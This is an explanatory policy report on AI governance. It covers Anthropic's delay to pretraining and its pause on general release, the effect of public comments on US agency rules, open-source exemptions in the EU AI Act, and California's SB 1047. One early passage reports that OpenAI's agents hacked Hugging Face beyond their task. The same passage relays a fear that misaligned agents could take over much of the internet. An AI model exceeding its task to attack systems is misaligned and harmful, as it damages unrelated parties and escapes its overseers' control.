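| Limit staff's use of one frontier model | More testing, monitoring and controls | No date given |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | A first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds AI | An experiment |

Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Alignment means making a model's behaviour fit what people intend and value. The six-week pause on pretraining is easy to confuse with the pause on general release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a public release, but in the passage of the essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares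 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), they apply to pretraining. The pause on general release changes release policy more directly because it withholds models from the public now, while the pause on pretraining postpones a model that does not exist yet.

#### Amodei's reasons

Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached, and that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the training delay. The company paused general release because it found its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required.

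According to the September essay, Amodei had concluded over the previous few months that AI companies needed to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), which was speeding up progress across the industry. Second, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, attacking targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet. Incidents therefore influenced Anthropic's general policy, although Amodei denied that one had led to this delay.

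He still rejected a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would have to wait for its benefits. Anthropic would keep competing while it argued for rules that slowed everyone down.

#### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects a much smaller effect. In its model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

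The two claims are compatible because they are about different delays. The six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run, while the estimate is of how much later AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Its staff can still test ideas with help from existing models, so much of what they learn will be ready when pretraining begins.

The 14-day wait could matter more, although it sounds shorter, because it would apply to each new frontier model. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by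 37 days. All these numbers depend on one model of how AI speeds up its own development, and Lifland stresses that the estimates for waiting periods are highly uncertain.

None of the estimates covers the pause on general release. The pause may do little to slow Anthropic's research, but it can immediately prevent misuse by denying people access to the model. The company also loses sales while the pause lasts.

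#### Did outside pressure matter?

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) said the company was "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while quietly weakening its safety pledges. The Center for AI Safety led the statement, which soon had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Nobel laureates in physics and economics, as well as people who otherwise have little in common, such as a co-founder of Hugging Face and the head of an institute that has long warned about superintelligence.

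On 19 November, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters. Police arrested about four of them, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Some protesters wanted Anthropic and other companies to ban recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, was among them.

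Amodei's essay came out 11 days later, but this does not show that the protest or the statement led to it, and Amodei did not credit either one. Pretraining was due to start in November, and he wrote only that the company had "recently" decided to delay it, so it may have made that decision before the protest and the statement. The decision also did not match what the critics wanted. The statement included no request for a delay or any other specific change, and the protesters wanted to ban something that Anthropic proposed only to slow down.

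*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) presents Amodei's proposal for an industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days as a response to safety researchers' concerns about self-improving AI. The AI Futures Project had already written about similar waiting periods. Outside researchers may therefore have supplied the idea, or at least made it familiar, even if campaigners did not force Anthropic to adopt it.

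Employee pressure is at least as plausible an influence as public pressure. In late July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies had signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Reece (2026) quotes its central claim, that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI replied that the world might at some point need to slow the development of frontier models. Amodei used the employees' phrase in the titles of both essays. He has also written that AI companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when recruits say they turned down a job over it. By his account, an employee's opinion of safety can influence a company in a way that signatures from outsiders may not.

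Another possible explanation is political. CyberScoop notes that the essay appeared less than a month after midterm elections in which many voters turned against AI and data centres, and that the Democrats, who had won the House, planned to make AI regulation a priority. A company that wants to shape a new law has good reason to show that it already follows the rules it proposes. This would still be a kind of public influence, but it would come from voters and be hard to trace to any one campaign.

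Anthropic may also have given up less by delaying than it appeared to. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors may have welcomed the caution, though Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption had also spread that weekend. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would use the delay for later stages of training, which it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a delay that was only for show.

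The evidence therefore does not show that outside pressure caused either the training delay or the pause on releases. The security and alignment problems Amodei described are enough to explain both, and he had committed to slowing down in September, two months before the statement and the protest. Campaigners may still have strengthened the position of employees who wanted more caution, but only people who took part in the decision could confirm this. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

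## Do public comments to government agencies change policy?

US federal agencies can make rules for a whole industry, and anyone can usually comment before they do. Comments change the details of rules fairly often, but there is much less evidence that they change an agency's main decision. Most US consultations on AI release have not involved a proposed rule, which gives commenters even less power.

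### How notice and comment works

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a rule first publishes a proposal and invites comments. The final rule must then take account of the comments and respond to the significant ones, according to *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), a guide from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP). Roughly speaking, a significant comment is one that, if correct, would require the agency to change the rule. Most agencies keep the proposal, comments and final rule in a public file called a docket, usually on Regulations.gov.

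The duty to respond gives comments their legal force. Levin (2025) explains that for decades courts treated this duty as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary, but in 2015 the Supreme Court described it as a procedural requirement that the Act itself imposes. Someone harmed by a rule can therefore ask a court to strike it down because the agency ignored a serious objection. Winning may achieve little, since the agency can often issue the same rule again with a better explanation.

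Agencies can also skip the procedure for military and foreign affairs, grants and contracts, and general statements of policy, according to Harvard EELP. An agency may also claim "good cause", which the Act does not define, if it finds that taking comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest.

These exceptions matter for AI because the government often treats access to powerful models as a question of national security. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights through an interim final rule, so it asked for comments only after issuing the rule. In May it announced that it would rescind the rule. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 took effect within a day, so the public had no chance to comment.

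### What a request for information leaves out

An agency can also publish a request for information to ask the public questions before it decides whether to act. Commenters have no proposed text to amend, the agency need not make a rule afterwards, and it has no general duty to respond to comments. If it ignores a commenter's argument, the commenter will usually have nothing to challenge in court. The advantage of commenting this early is that officials who have not yet drafted anything may be more open to a different approach than officials defending a published proposal.

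The two main federal consultations on open models, in 2024 and 2025, were both of this kind. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) identified 40 federal consultations that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. Ten agencies ran them, and they received 13,698 comments in total. The researchers could not test whether the comments had influenced regulation, because many of the consultations had not led to any regulation.

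The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) has a widely used scale for how much say officials give the public. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Level | What officials promise | Example for a rule on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To give people balanced information | Publish a guide to the rule |
| Consult | To listen, and explain how comments affected the decision | Invite comments on a draft |
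| Involve | To work with people throughout, so that their concerns shape the options | Hold workshops while drafting |
| Collaborate | To develop the options and choose between them with the public | Write the rule with a joint panel |
| Empower | To carry out what the public decides | Hold a binding referendum |

Notice-and-comment rulemaking and requests for information are both at the "consult" level, but only the first is backed by a legal duty. The scale measures what officials promise, which may differ from what happens. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in 2025 without formal consultation, and an agency could hold workshops for a year and still do what it had planned.

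### How often agencies act on comments

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, November 2026), the largest study of American rulemaking comments, collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies over ten years. About 30.6 million of them went to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet services.

There were too many comments for people to read, so the researchers grouped those with nearly identical text, then used language models to divide the comments into separate claims. They also divided proposed and final rules into provisions, each containing a single requirement, permission or exception. They then used one program to find claims and provisions with similar meanings, a second to score the likely pairs, and a language model to decide which pairs matched. They linked comments to agencies' published responses in much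 the same way.

To check the method, they ran it on a 2017 FCC proceeding in which the agency had cited individual comments. It found 88% of the links that an earlier researcher had identified. The scoring program did badly at six agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, for which it had few examples to check against, so the overall figures are more reliable than those for individual agencies.

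The researchers could link only about 18% of all comments to an agency response. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. For the rest, they mostly acknowledged the comment without taking a position, or their position was unclear.

Spangher and colleagues also compared the wording of comments with the wording of final rules.

| Comments matched to | Agency used the commenter's wording | Agency adopted the substance in its own words |
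|---|---|---|
| A provision that the agency modified | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| A provision that the agency added | 26% | 32% |

The 11% to 26% figures cover only comments that matched a provision the agency had changed or added, not all comments. Where the researchers could compare a proposal with its final rule, agencies had kept 49% of the proposed provisions unchanged, dropped 43% and modified 8%. Suppose a proposal draws 1,000 comments, 100 of them concern provisions that the agency later modifies, and the agency adds nothing new. At a rate of 10.8%, the agency would adopt wording from about 11 comments, or roughly 1% of the total.

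The figures also omit some successes, because a commenter who persuades an agency to delete a requirement, or to keep one that others opposed, adds no wording to the final rule.

Shared wording does not prove that a comment caused a change. People who checked a sample of the cases that the software had labelled as direct borrowing confirmed 80% of them. Even in the confirmed cases, the agency might have heard the same suggestion in a meeting or from another department. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites research showing that organised groups have extensive influence before the formal comment period begins.

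#### Citations without changes

Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary of the study, agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that agencies cite objections to show courts that they considered them, while keeping their freedom to decide.

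Love's result is closer to DOCKET's than it first appears. In Love's study, about two-thirds of citations came with no change, so about a third came with one. In DOCKET, agencies fully or partly agreed with 36% of the comments they answered. The similarity may be a coincidence because the studies counted different things, but both suggest that agencies more often refuse or merely acknowledge a comment than concede to it. A citation without a change doesn't always mean the commenter failed, since some commenters write to support the proposal as it stands.

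The strongest evidence that comments are not a main cause of change comes from a study of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), Jianing Fan and Yue Yao studied 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings. They compared the proposed and final versions of each obligation, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. Most revisions concerned obligations that no commenter had addressed. Within a single rulemaking, neither the amount of comment an obligation attracted nor the type of commenter was clearly associated with how the obligation changed.

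Agencies evidently make many changes to proposed rules for their own reasons. Andrew Leahey estimated on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog that only about 32% of proposed obligations survive recognisably into the final rule. DOCKET's figure is 57%. The estimate depends on how much rewriting a researcher allows before calling an obligation new. On either figure, seeing a requested change made is weak evidence that the comment had influence, because the provision had a fair chance of changing anyway.

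Success also depends on what commenters ask for. *When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, found that agencies writing rules with large economic effects made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters wanted only clearer language, and significantly less often when they wanted substantive changes. Objections to a rule's legal basis drew much more detailed replies but rarely changed the policy. Someone who asks an agency to define "publicly available" therefore has a better chance than someone who asks it to abandon the rule.

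### The 2024 consultation on open weights

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights. The order covered models with at least tens of billions of weights that could pose a serious danger, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) ran the consultation and asked about the risks and benefits of publishing such weights and what the government should do about them.

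NTIA took comments from late February until 27 March 2024. According to *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), its notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most commenters answered only a few. Aaronson and Moreno sorted the commenters by how they described themselves.

| Who commented | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Companies | 30 | 9% |
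| Universities and research groups | 25 | 8% |
| Non-profit groups | 17 | 5% |
| Business and trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Others | 4 | 1% |

Eighty-one of the individuals commented anonymously, and they strongly favoured open models. NTIA did little to publicise the consultation beyond speeches in Washington and the official notice, so most people who replied probably already followed the debate.

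These numbers add up to 326, but NTIA reported 332 comments. Neither source explains the difference. Aaronson and Moreno counted published comments, and NTIA may not have published every comment it received. In a similar consultation, the Australian government published only 447 of the 510 submissions it received. NTIA may also have counted duplicates that the researchers merged. Six comments are less than 2% of the total, so the gap hardly affects the breakdown.

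#### What NTIA advised

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) considered restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and actively promoting openness. It recommended monitoring and advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time.

NTIA based its advice on marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing technology. It also asked whether a future model would add anything to the open models already in circulation, which a new restriction could not recall. It concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

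Supporters of open models thus avoided a recommendation for immediate limits. People who wanted more caution also gained something, because NTIA kept restrictions as an option. It recommended that the government track dangerous abilities, set thresholds for action and develop criteria for which models should be tested before developers publish the weights. An appendix gave the example of an AI model that helps someone build a weapon. In that example, the case for limiting access to the model or the materials is stronger when the person needs less training and when the materials are easier to buy.

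NTIA also acknowledged that waiting for evidence has a weakness. Researchers mostly study models after release, so they might not find proof that a model is too dangerous to publish until its weights are already public.

#### Did the comments influence the report?

Aaronson and Moreno concluded that officials had not shown how comments affected the result. They rated the consultation on an expanded version of the IAP2 scale, which has separate steps for acknowledging comments and being responsive to them. The United States, Australia and Colombia all reached "acknowledge" but not "responsive". Their standard was demanding. Australia had published an account of what people said and connected some of it to actions, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards, yet it scored no higher than Colombia, which issued its final plan six days after comments closed.

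Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group that had sent a comment, believed the comments had informed NTIA's report. It had an interest in thinking so, but NTIA's citations give that view considerable support. NTIA wrote that it had based its findings "in large part" on the comments and its meetings with outside experts, and it quoted many comments by name in its endnotes.

One endnote quotes 17 commenters, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, Public Knowledge and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, to support the statement that commenters generally agreed with using marginal risk. Another endnote collects estimates of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted stricter rules, estimated about 18 months, while the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Meta said nobody could give a general estimate. NTIA then recommended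 that the government measure this gap, because a closed model's abilities give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do.

So the claim that NTIA did not share what it heard is overstated, but quoting a comment does not show that it changed anyone's mind. NTIA had already asked commenters how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed ones, so they did not introduce the comparison, though they probably gave NTIA a better method for making it. All 17 comments quoted on marginal risk in the endnotes came from organisations or groups of specialists, although individuals sent about three-quarters of all comments.

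The main recommendation is harder to trace. The Johns Hopkins centre had advised against export controls on open models for now but wanted the government to prepare them in case they became necessary. NTIA's advice closely matches this. However, NTIA cited that passage in a note about uncertainty and did not credit it for the recommendation. An agency might also reach a compromise like monitoring on its own when the evidence is thin and the commenters disagree.

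The comments therefore supplied much of the report's evidence and some of its reasoning, and they may have made NTIA more confident in advising against restrictions. There is no good evidence that they prevented a ban, because the government had not proposed one. Aaronson and Moreno are right that NTIA could have made the comments' influence much easier to judge. It could have listed the main recommendations it received, said which it rejected and explained why.

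The report was only advice to the president. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned it, and his administration began its own consultation.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

On 6 February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked what priorities a new AI Action Plan should contain. It listed open-source development among about twenty possible topics and took comments until 15 March. It received more than 10,000, roughly thirty times as many as NTIA had.

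The administration published the plan on 23 July. It called for the United States to have leading open models "founded on American values" and said that the choice between open and closed release was "fundamentally up to the developer". It also recommended that the government try to make computing power easier for start-ups and universities to obtain, and that NTIA bring companies and other groups together to encourage small businesses to use open models.

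| | 2024 consultation | 2025 consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Open weights | All of AI policy |
| Time for comments | About a month | About five weeks |
| Comments received | 332 | More than 10,000 |
| Position on open models | No restrictions for now, with monitoring | Active support |
| Credit given to comments | Many quoted by name | None linked to the advice on open models |

The plan was closer to what open-source advocates wanted than NTIA's report had been. Companies and groups that develop or host open models had asked for support in their comments, and the plan matched much of what they requested. But the change of government explains the result at least as well. Several of Trump's advisers had favoured open models before the consultation began, and DeepSeek's R1, released that January, had raised the prospect of developers around the world building on Chinese models. The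 plan similarly argued that open models had strategic value because they could become global standards.

The administration's handling of copyright also suggests that comments did not determine its priorities. More than 400 people in film, music and television signed a letter to the same consultation opposing an exemption that would let AI companies train on copyrighted work without permission, and many artists sent their own comments. OpenAI and Google had argued for the right to train on such material. The plan did not mention copyright, so neither side got what it had asked for.

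Comments are more likely to have influenced the plan's practical recommendations than its general support for openness. Officials who already supported open models could learn from a university that its researchers lacked computing power, or from a small company that it did not know which model to choose. The administration never said which suggestions came from comments, so this is a guess.

### How to turn a slogan into a useful comment

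An official who reads "Do not ban open models" learns what the commenter wants, but not which part of a rule is wrong or what should replace it. The best available evidence about what officials find useful is a survey of 115 former EPA regulators by Rachel Topazian and colleagues. According to Tran and colleagues, the regulators valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. The survey covered one agency outside AI and recorded what regulators said they valued, not what they acted on, but its results fit the finding that agencies act most readily on narrow requests.

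Suppose an agency proposes a rule on powerful models. Section 4(b) of this invented rule would forbid a developer to publish a model's weights until the agency approved the release, which could take 180 days. Appendix A lists tests of whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons. A university laboratory that opposes the rule might write:

> Section 4(b) would delay the publication of models that add little risk. Our laboratory adapts open-weight models to find faults in software used by 41 small water utilities, which cannot send that software to an outside company. We used six new models last year. Five of them scored lower on every test in Appendix A than a model that was already public. The attached file gives the scores and our method. Waiting 180 days for those five would have delayed repairs without denying attackers any ability that the tests measure. We propose adding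 to section 4(b): "This requirement does not apply to a model that scores no higher on any test in Appendix A than the best score achieved by a model whose weights were public on 1 January 2026."

The comment names section 4(b), so the official responsible for that section knows what to do with it. It describes a cost that the agency may not have known about and includes data that officials can check. Its proposed wording would keep the rule for the most capable models, which makes it easier to accept than a demand to withdraw the rule.

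The fixed date addresses the agency's probable objection that each release could otherwise raise the limit for the next. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models has the same problem. If a comment answers the obvious objection, the agency doesn't have to reject a reasonable idea over a drafting flaw.

Someone who wants slower release can use the same method. They could turn "Dangerous models should not be open" into a comment on Appendix A that tests of a finished model may miss what it can do after an attacker removes its safeguards. NTIA cited research in which removing the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models cost less than $200. The commenter could propose this sentence: "The developer shall also run each test on a version of the model that it has further trained to perform as well as possible on that test." OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss-120b, which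 is evidence that a developer can comply.

A commenter who might later sue should also state any legal objections clearly, even though such objections rarely change a rule at this stage. Courts often refuse to consider an argument that nobody raised during the comment period.

A request for information contains no proposed text to amend, so the commenter should choose one of the agency's numbered questions and answer it thoroughly. In 2024, NTIA asked about the gap between open and closed models, and it quoted several commenters who answered with a number and explained how they had arrived at it. A commenter can still propose wording for a recommendation in the agency's report.

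Length matters less than content, but a very short comment may not get much attention. Tran and colleagues excluded attachments under two pages from their study because earlier research had found that these rarely contained much substance. A language model can help with drafting, though Spangher and colleagues found that model-written comments tended to lack the specific evidence and personal experience that people provide. The laboratory's comment provides these through the test scores and the 41 utilities, which the agency could not have got from anyone else.

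## How have open-source advocates and safety groups shaped laws in Europe and the US states?

Legislatures can create new duties for AI companies, while agencies mostly work within powers they already have. Since 2023, open-source advocates and safety groups have both influenced AI laws in Europe and the US states. Open-source developers obtained exemptions from some paperwork, and safety groups obtained the first binding duties on frontier developers. In California and New York, however, safety groups lost the provisions that would have forbidden a dangerous release.

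### Open-source models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Under this draft, someone who only published a model had no duties unless someone built it into a high-risk system. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had to agree on a final text, and both wanted to regulate models more directly. The Council's position of December 2022 applied many of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI, including open-source software. In June 2023 Parliament proposed duties for all "foundation models", meaning general models that others can adapt. Its text exempted most open-source components, but not open-source foundation models.

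Open Future, a European group that works on open access to knowledge, says Parliament's rules prompted it to join GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI and LAION in a July 2023 position paper. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* made five requests.

| Request in 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | A description in the preamble, but no binding definition |
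| No duties for sharing open components in public repositories | Largely granted, but not for general-purpose models |
| Involve open-source developers in the work of a new AI Office | An AI Office and an advisory forum, with no seat reserved for them |
| Let researchers run limited tests in real-world conditions | Not included in the research exemption |
| Fit the duties on foundation models to their use and scale | Granted, with heavier duties above a threshold |

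The last request mattered most for people who publish model weights. Parliament's draft required a quality management system, possible outside audits, records of energy use, and documentation kept for ten years. Volunteer projects often have no legal staff and train on borrowed computers whose energy use they cannot measure. EleutherAI was an informal group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, so it was unclear who would have kept its documentation for ten years.

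#### What open models are excused from

The final Act does not require open-source developers to keep technical documentation for regulators or prepare documentation for companies that build on their models. Open-source developers based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. To qualify for these exemptions, developers must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of July 2026, still contains the documentation exemption.

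Developers of open models must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data because, according to the Act's preamble, published weights do not necessarily reveal what data a developer used or whether it respected copyright. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) describes a separate exemption for complete AI systems released under open-source licences, which does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited uses or systems that interact directly with people.

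Many models that people call open do not qualify. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. MiniMax's M2.7 would therefore not qualify, because companies need written permission to use it commercially.

#### Above the threshold

The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that total is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the pieces of text used in training. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By this estimate, the training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, nearly four times the threshold.

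The developer of such a model must test it, including by simulating attacks, reduce any systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Recital 104* says that publishing the model under an open-source licence does not by itself exempt the developer from these duties. They are harder to meet once the weights are public and the developer no longer controls the copies.

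### Who secured the exemption?

The joint paper came before the final negotiations, and the Act's two levels of duties closely match the paper's fifth request. But the Act was more lenient than the paper had asked. The six organisations had accepted that every foundation model on the market should meet basic requirements for documentation and risk assessment. Legislators excused ordinary open models from most of the documentation and applied the main risk duties only to models above the threshold.

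Governments probably account for much of the difference. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France wanted to protect Mistral, a Paris company that published the weights of some of its models and lobbied against strict rules. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. The three countries had nearly half of the EU's population and needed only one more government to block the law in the Council.

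Negotiators had been discussing different levels of duties since October, before the three governments set out their position. The open-source groups may well have contributed to the idea of different levels, and their paper gave legislators practical reasons for it, such as the volunteers' lack of staff. But the groups had no votes in the Council, and they would probably have won less without the governments and companies that wanted lighter rules.

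The Future of Life Institute, a safety group, campaigned for the Act to cover general-purpose AI, which the Commission's proposal had largely left out. The final Act imposed binding duties on the most powerful models, open or closed, despite the three governments' opposition. The campaigners deserve only part of the credit, because ChatGPT's popularity had made the subject hard for legislators to ignore.

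### How outsiders helped to write the EU's code of practice

The Act describes the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, and a code of practice sets out how developers can meet them. The Commission's AI Office invited companies, researchers, civil society groups and copyright owners to take part, and nearly 1,000 people did. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the drafts, which participants discussed in meetings and commented on in writing. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025.

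This gave outsiders more influence than a single round of comments would have, because they could see how the chairs had responded and object again, but they did not vote on the text. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access.

Civil society groups objected most strongly to a change in the list of risks. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they could choose to consider. The final code names four risks that they must always assess:

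- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

It also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The groups got back part of what the third draft had removed, but a developer may still conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk.

Companies complained that some drafts went beyond the Act. In February 2025 Google objected to the provisions on copyright and outside testing. The final code dropped an earlier provision that developers make reasonable efforts to check how suppliers of training data had dealt with copyright. It kept the requirement for outside testing, with some exceptions.

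Because the code is voluntary, companies could threaten not to sign it. The Commission had reason to take that threat seriously, since the code would have been of little use without the main developers. Civil society groups had no comparable leverage. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said exceeded the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under Article 53, a company that does not sign must still show the Commission that it complies with the law in some other way.

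### What California's SB 1047 required before release

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Its co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Safety groups were therefore involved from the start, while most open-source groups responded to a bill that had already been written.

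The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to:

- test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack costing at least $500 million
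- record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them
- take reasonable care to put safeguards in place

The developer could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a fine of up to 10% of the computing cost of training, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $150 million of computing, the limits would have been $15 million and $45 million.

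#### Why open-source developers feared liability

Anyone who downloads a model can change it, and the March version held the original developer responsible for foreseeing such changes. It counted a model as hazardous even if the danger would appear only after outside experts modified it. The developer also had to certify some safety findings under penalty of perjury.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, warned Wiener in an August letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that companies would respond by no longer releasing open models. Smaller firms would then lose models they could not afford to train themselves. *Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face Provide Comments on California's SB 1047* (Mozilla, 2024) compares an open model to a word processor, whose developer cannot guarantee that nobody will write a ransom note with it. The three organisations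 supported the aim of safe development, but wanted the law to divide responsibility according to what each person could control.

Wiener changed the bill several times. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund described the last large set of changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Objection | Final bill |
|---|---|
| People who adapt models would take on a developer's duties | Only those who spend more than $10 million on fine-tuning could do so |
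| Nobody can shut down other people's copies | The shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled |
| "Reasonable assurance" of safety is too vague and demanding | "Reasonable care", a familiar standard in injury law |
| A mistake could lead to prosecution for perjury | No new criminal penalty |
| A new state agency would have too much power | No new division; an existing agency, overseen by a board with an open-source member |

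Under these rules, a start-up that spent $2 million adapting a published model would have had no duties, but one that spent $12 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations would have counted as a developer itself.

The $10 million threshold protected people who modified models, but did much less for those who published them. The original developer's safety plan still had to cover later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. Another amendment limited the developer's responsibility to harm that its own model had caused or materially enabled, so the developer would not be liable if an attacker could have done as much without the model. Read literally, the bill's definition of a modified copy also included some fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million but left out cheaper fine-tuning, which was probably not what Wiener intended.

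#### The case for and against the bill

Supporters argued that developers should have to check for catastrophic risks before releasing a model's weights, because they cannot recall them afterward. Safety training is easy to remove, so tests of the original version alone may be misleading. Only the developer can test the model before publication, and OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b later showed that a developer can test a modified version too. The bill required reasonable care rather than perfect safety, and it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

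Opponents replied that tests cannot cover everything that millions of people might do with a model. A developer might not learn what counted as reasonable care until a court decided after a disaster. Companies that sell access to closed models can add filters and block users, so they could meet the standard more easily than companies that publish weights. The bill might therefore have reduced the number of open models without banning any, leaving researchers and small firms dependent on a few suppliers.

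The two sides disagreed most about what a developer should do if it could not tell whether a modified model would be dangerous. Supporters wanted the developer to wait, while opponents thought the public would lose too much if harmless models were delayed. The bill might have worked well when tests clearly showed that a model was safe or dangerous, but it would have been much harder to apply when the results were unclear.

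#### Who was on each side

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged the governor to sign it. Anthropic asked for major changes in July and, after the August amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, as did Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with holdings in nearly 100 AI developers, including open-source ones. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* stressed the benefits of open models. IBM and Meta had launched the alliance, and Meta had a clear commercial interest in publishing weights. Volunteers and large companies therefore made some of the same arguments for different reasons.

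Wiener told TechCrunch, as quoted in Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, that he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry, and that earlier changes had met the needs of open-source developers. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had sent their letter only a week before the August amendments, so it probably added to existing pressure. Anthropic had asked for several of the same changes earlier, and probably deserves more credit for the removal of the new state division. The fine-tuning threshold addressed a concern raised mainly by open-source developers, so they have a better claim to credit for that change.

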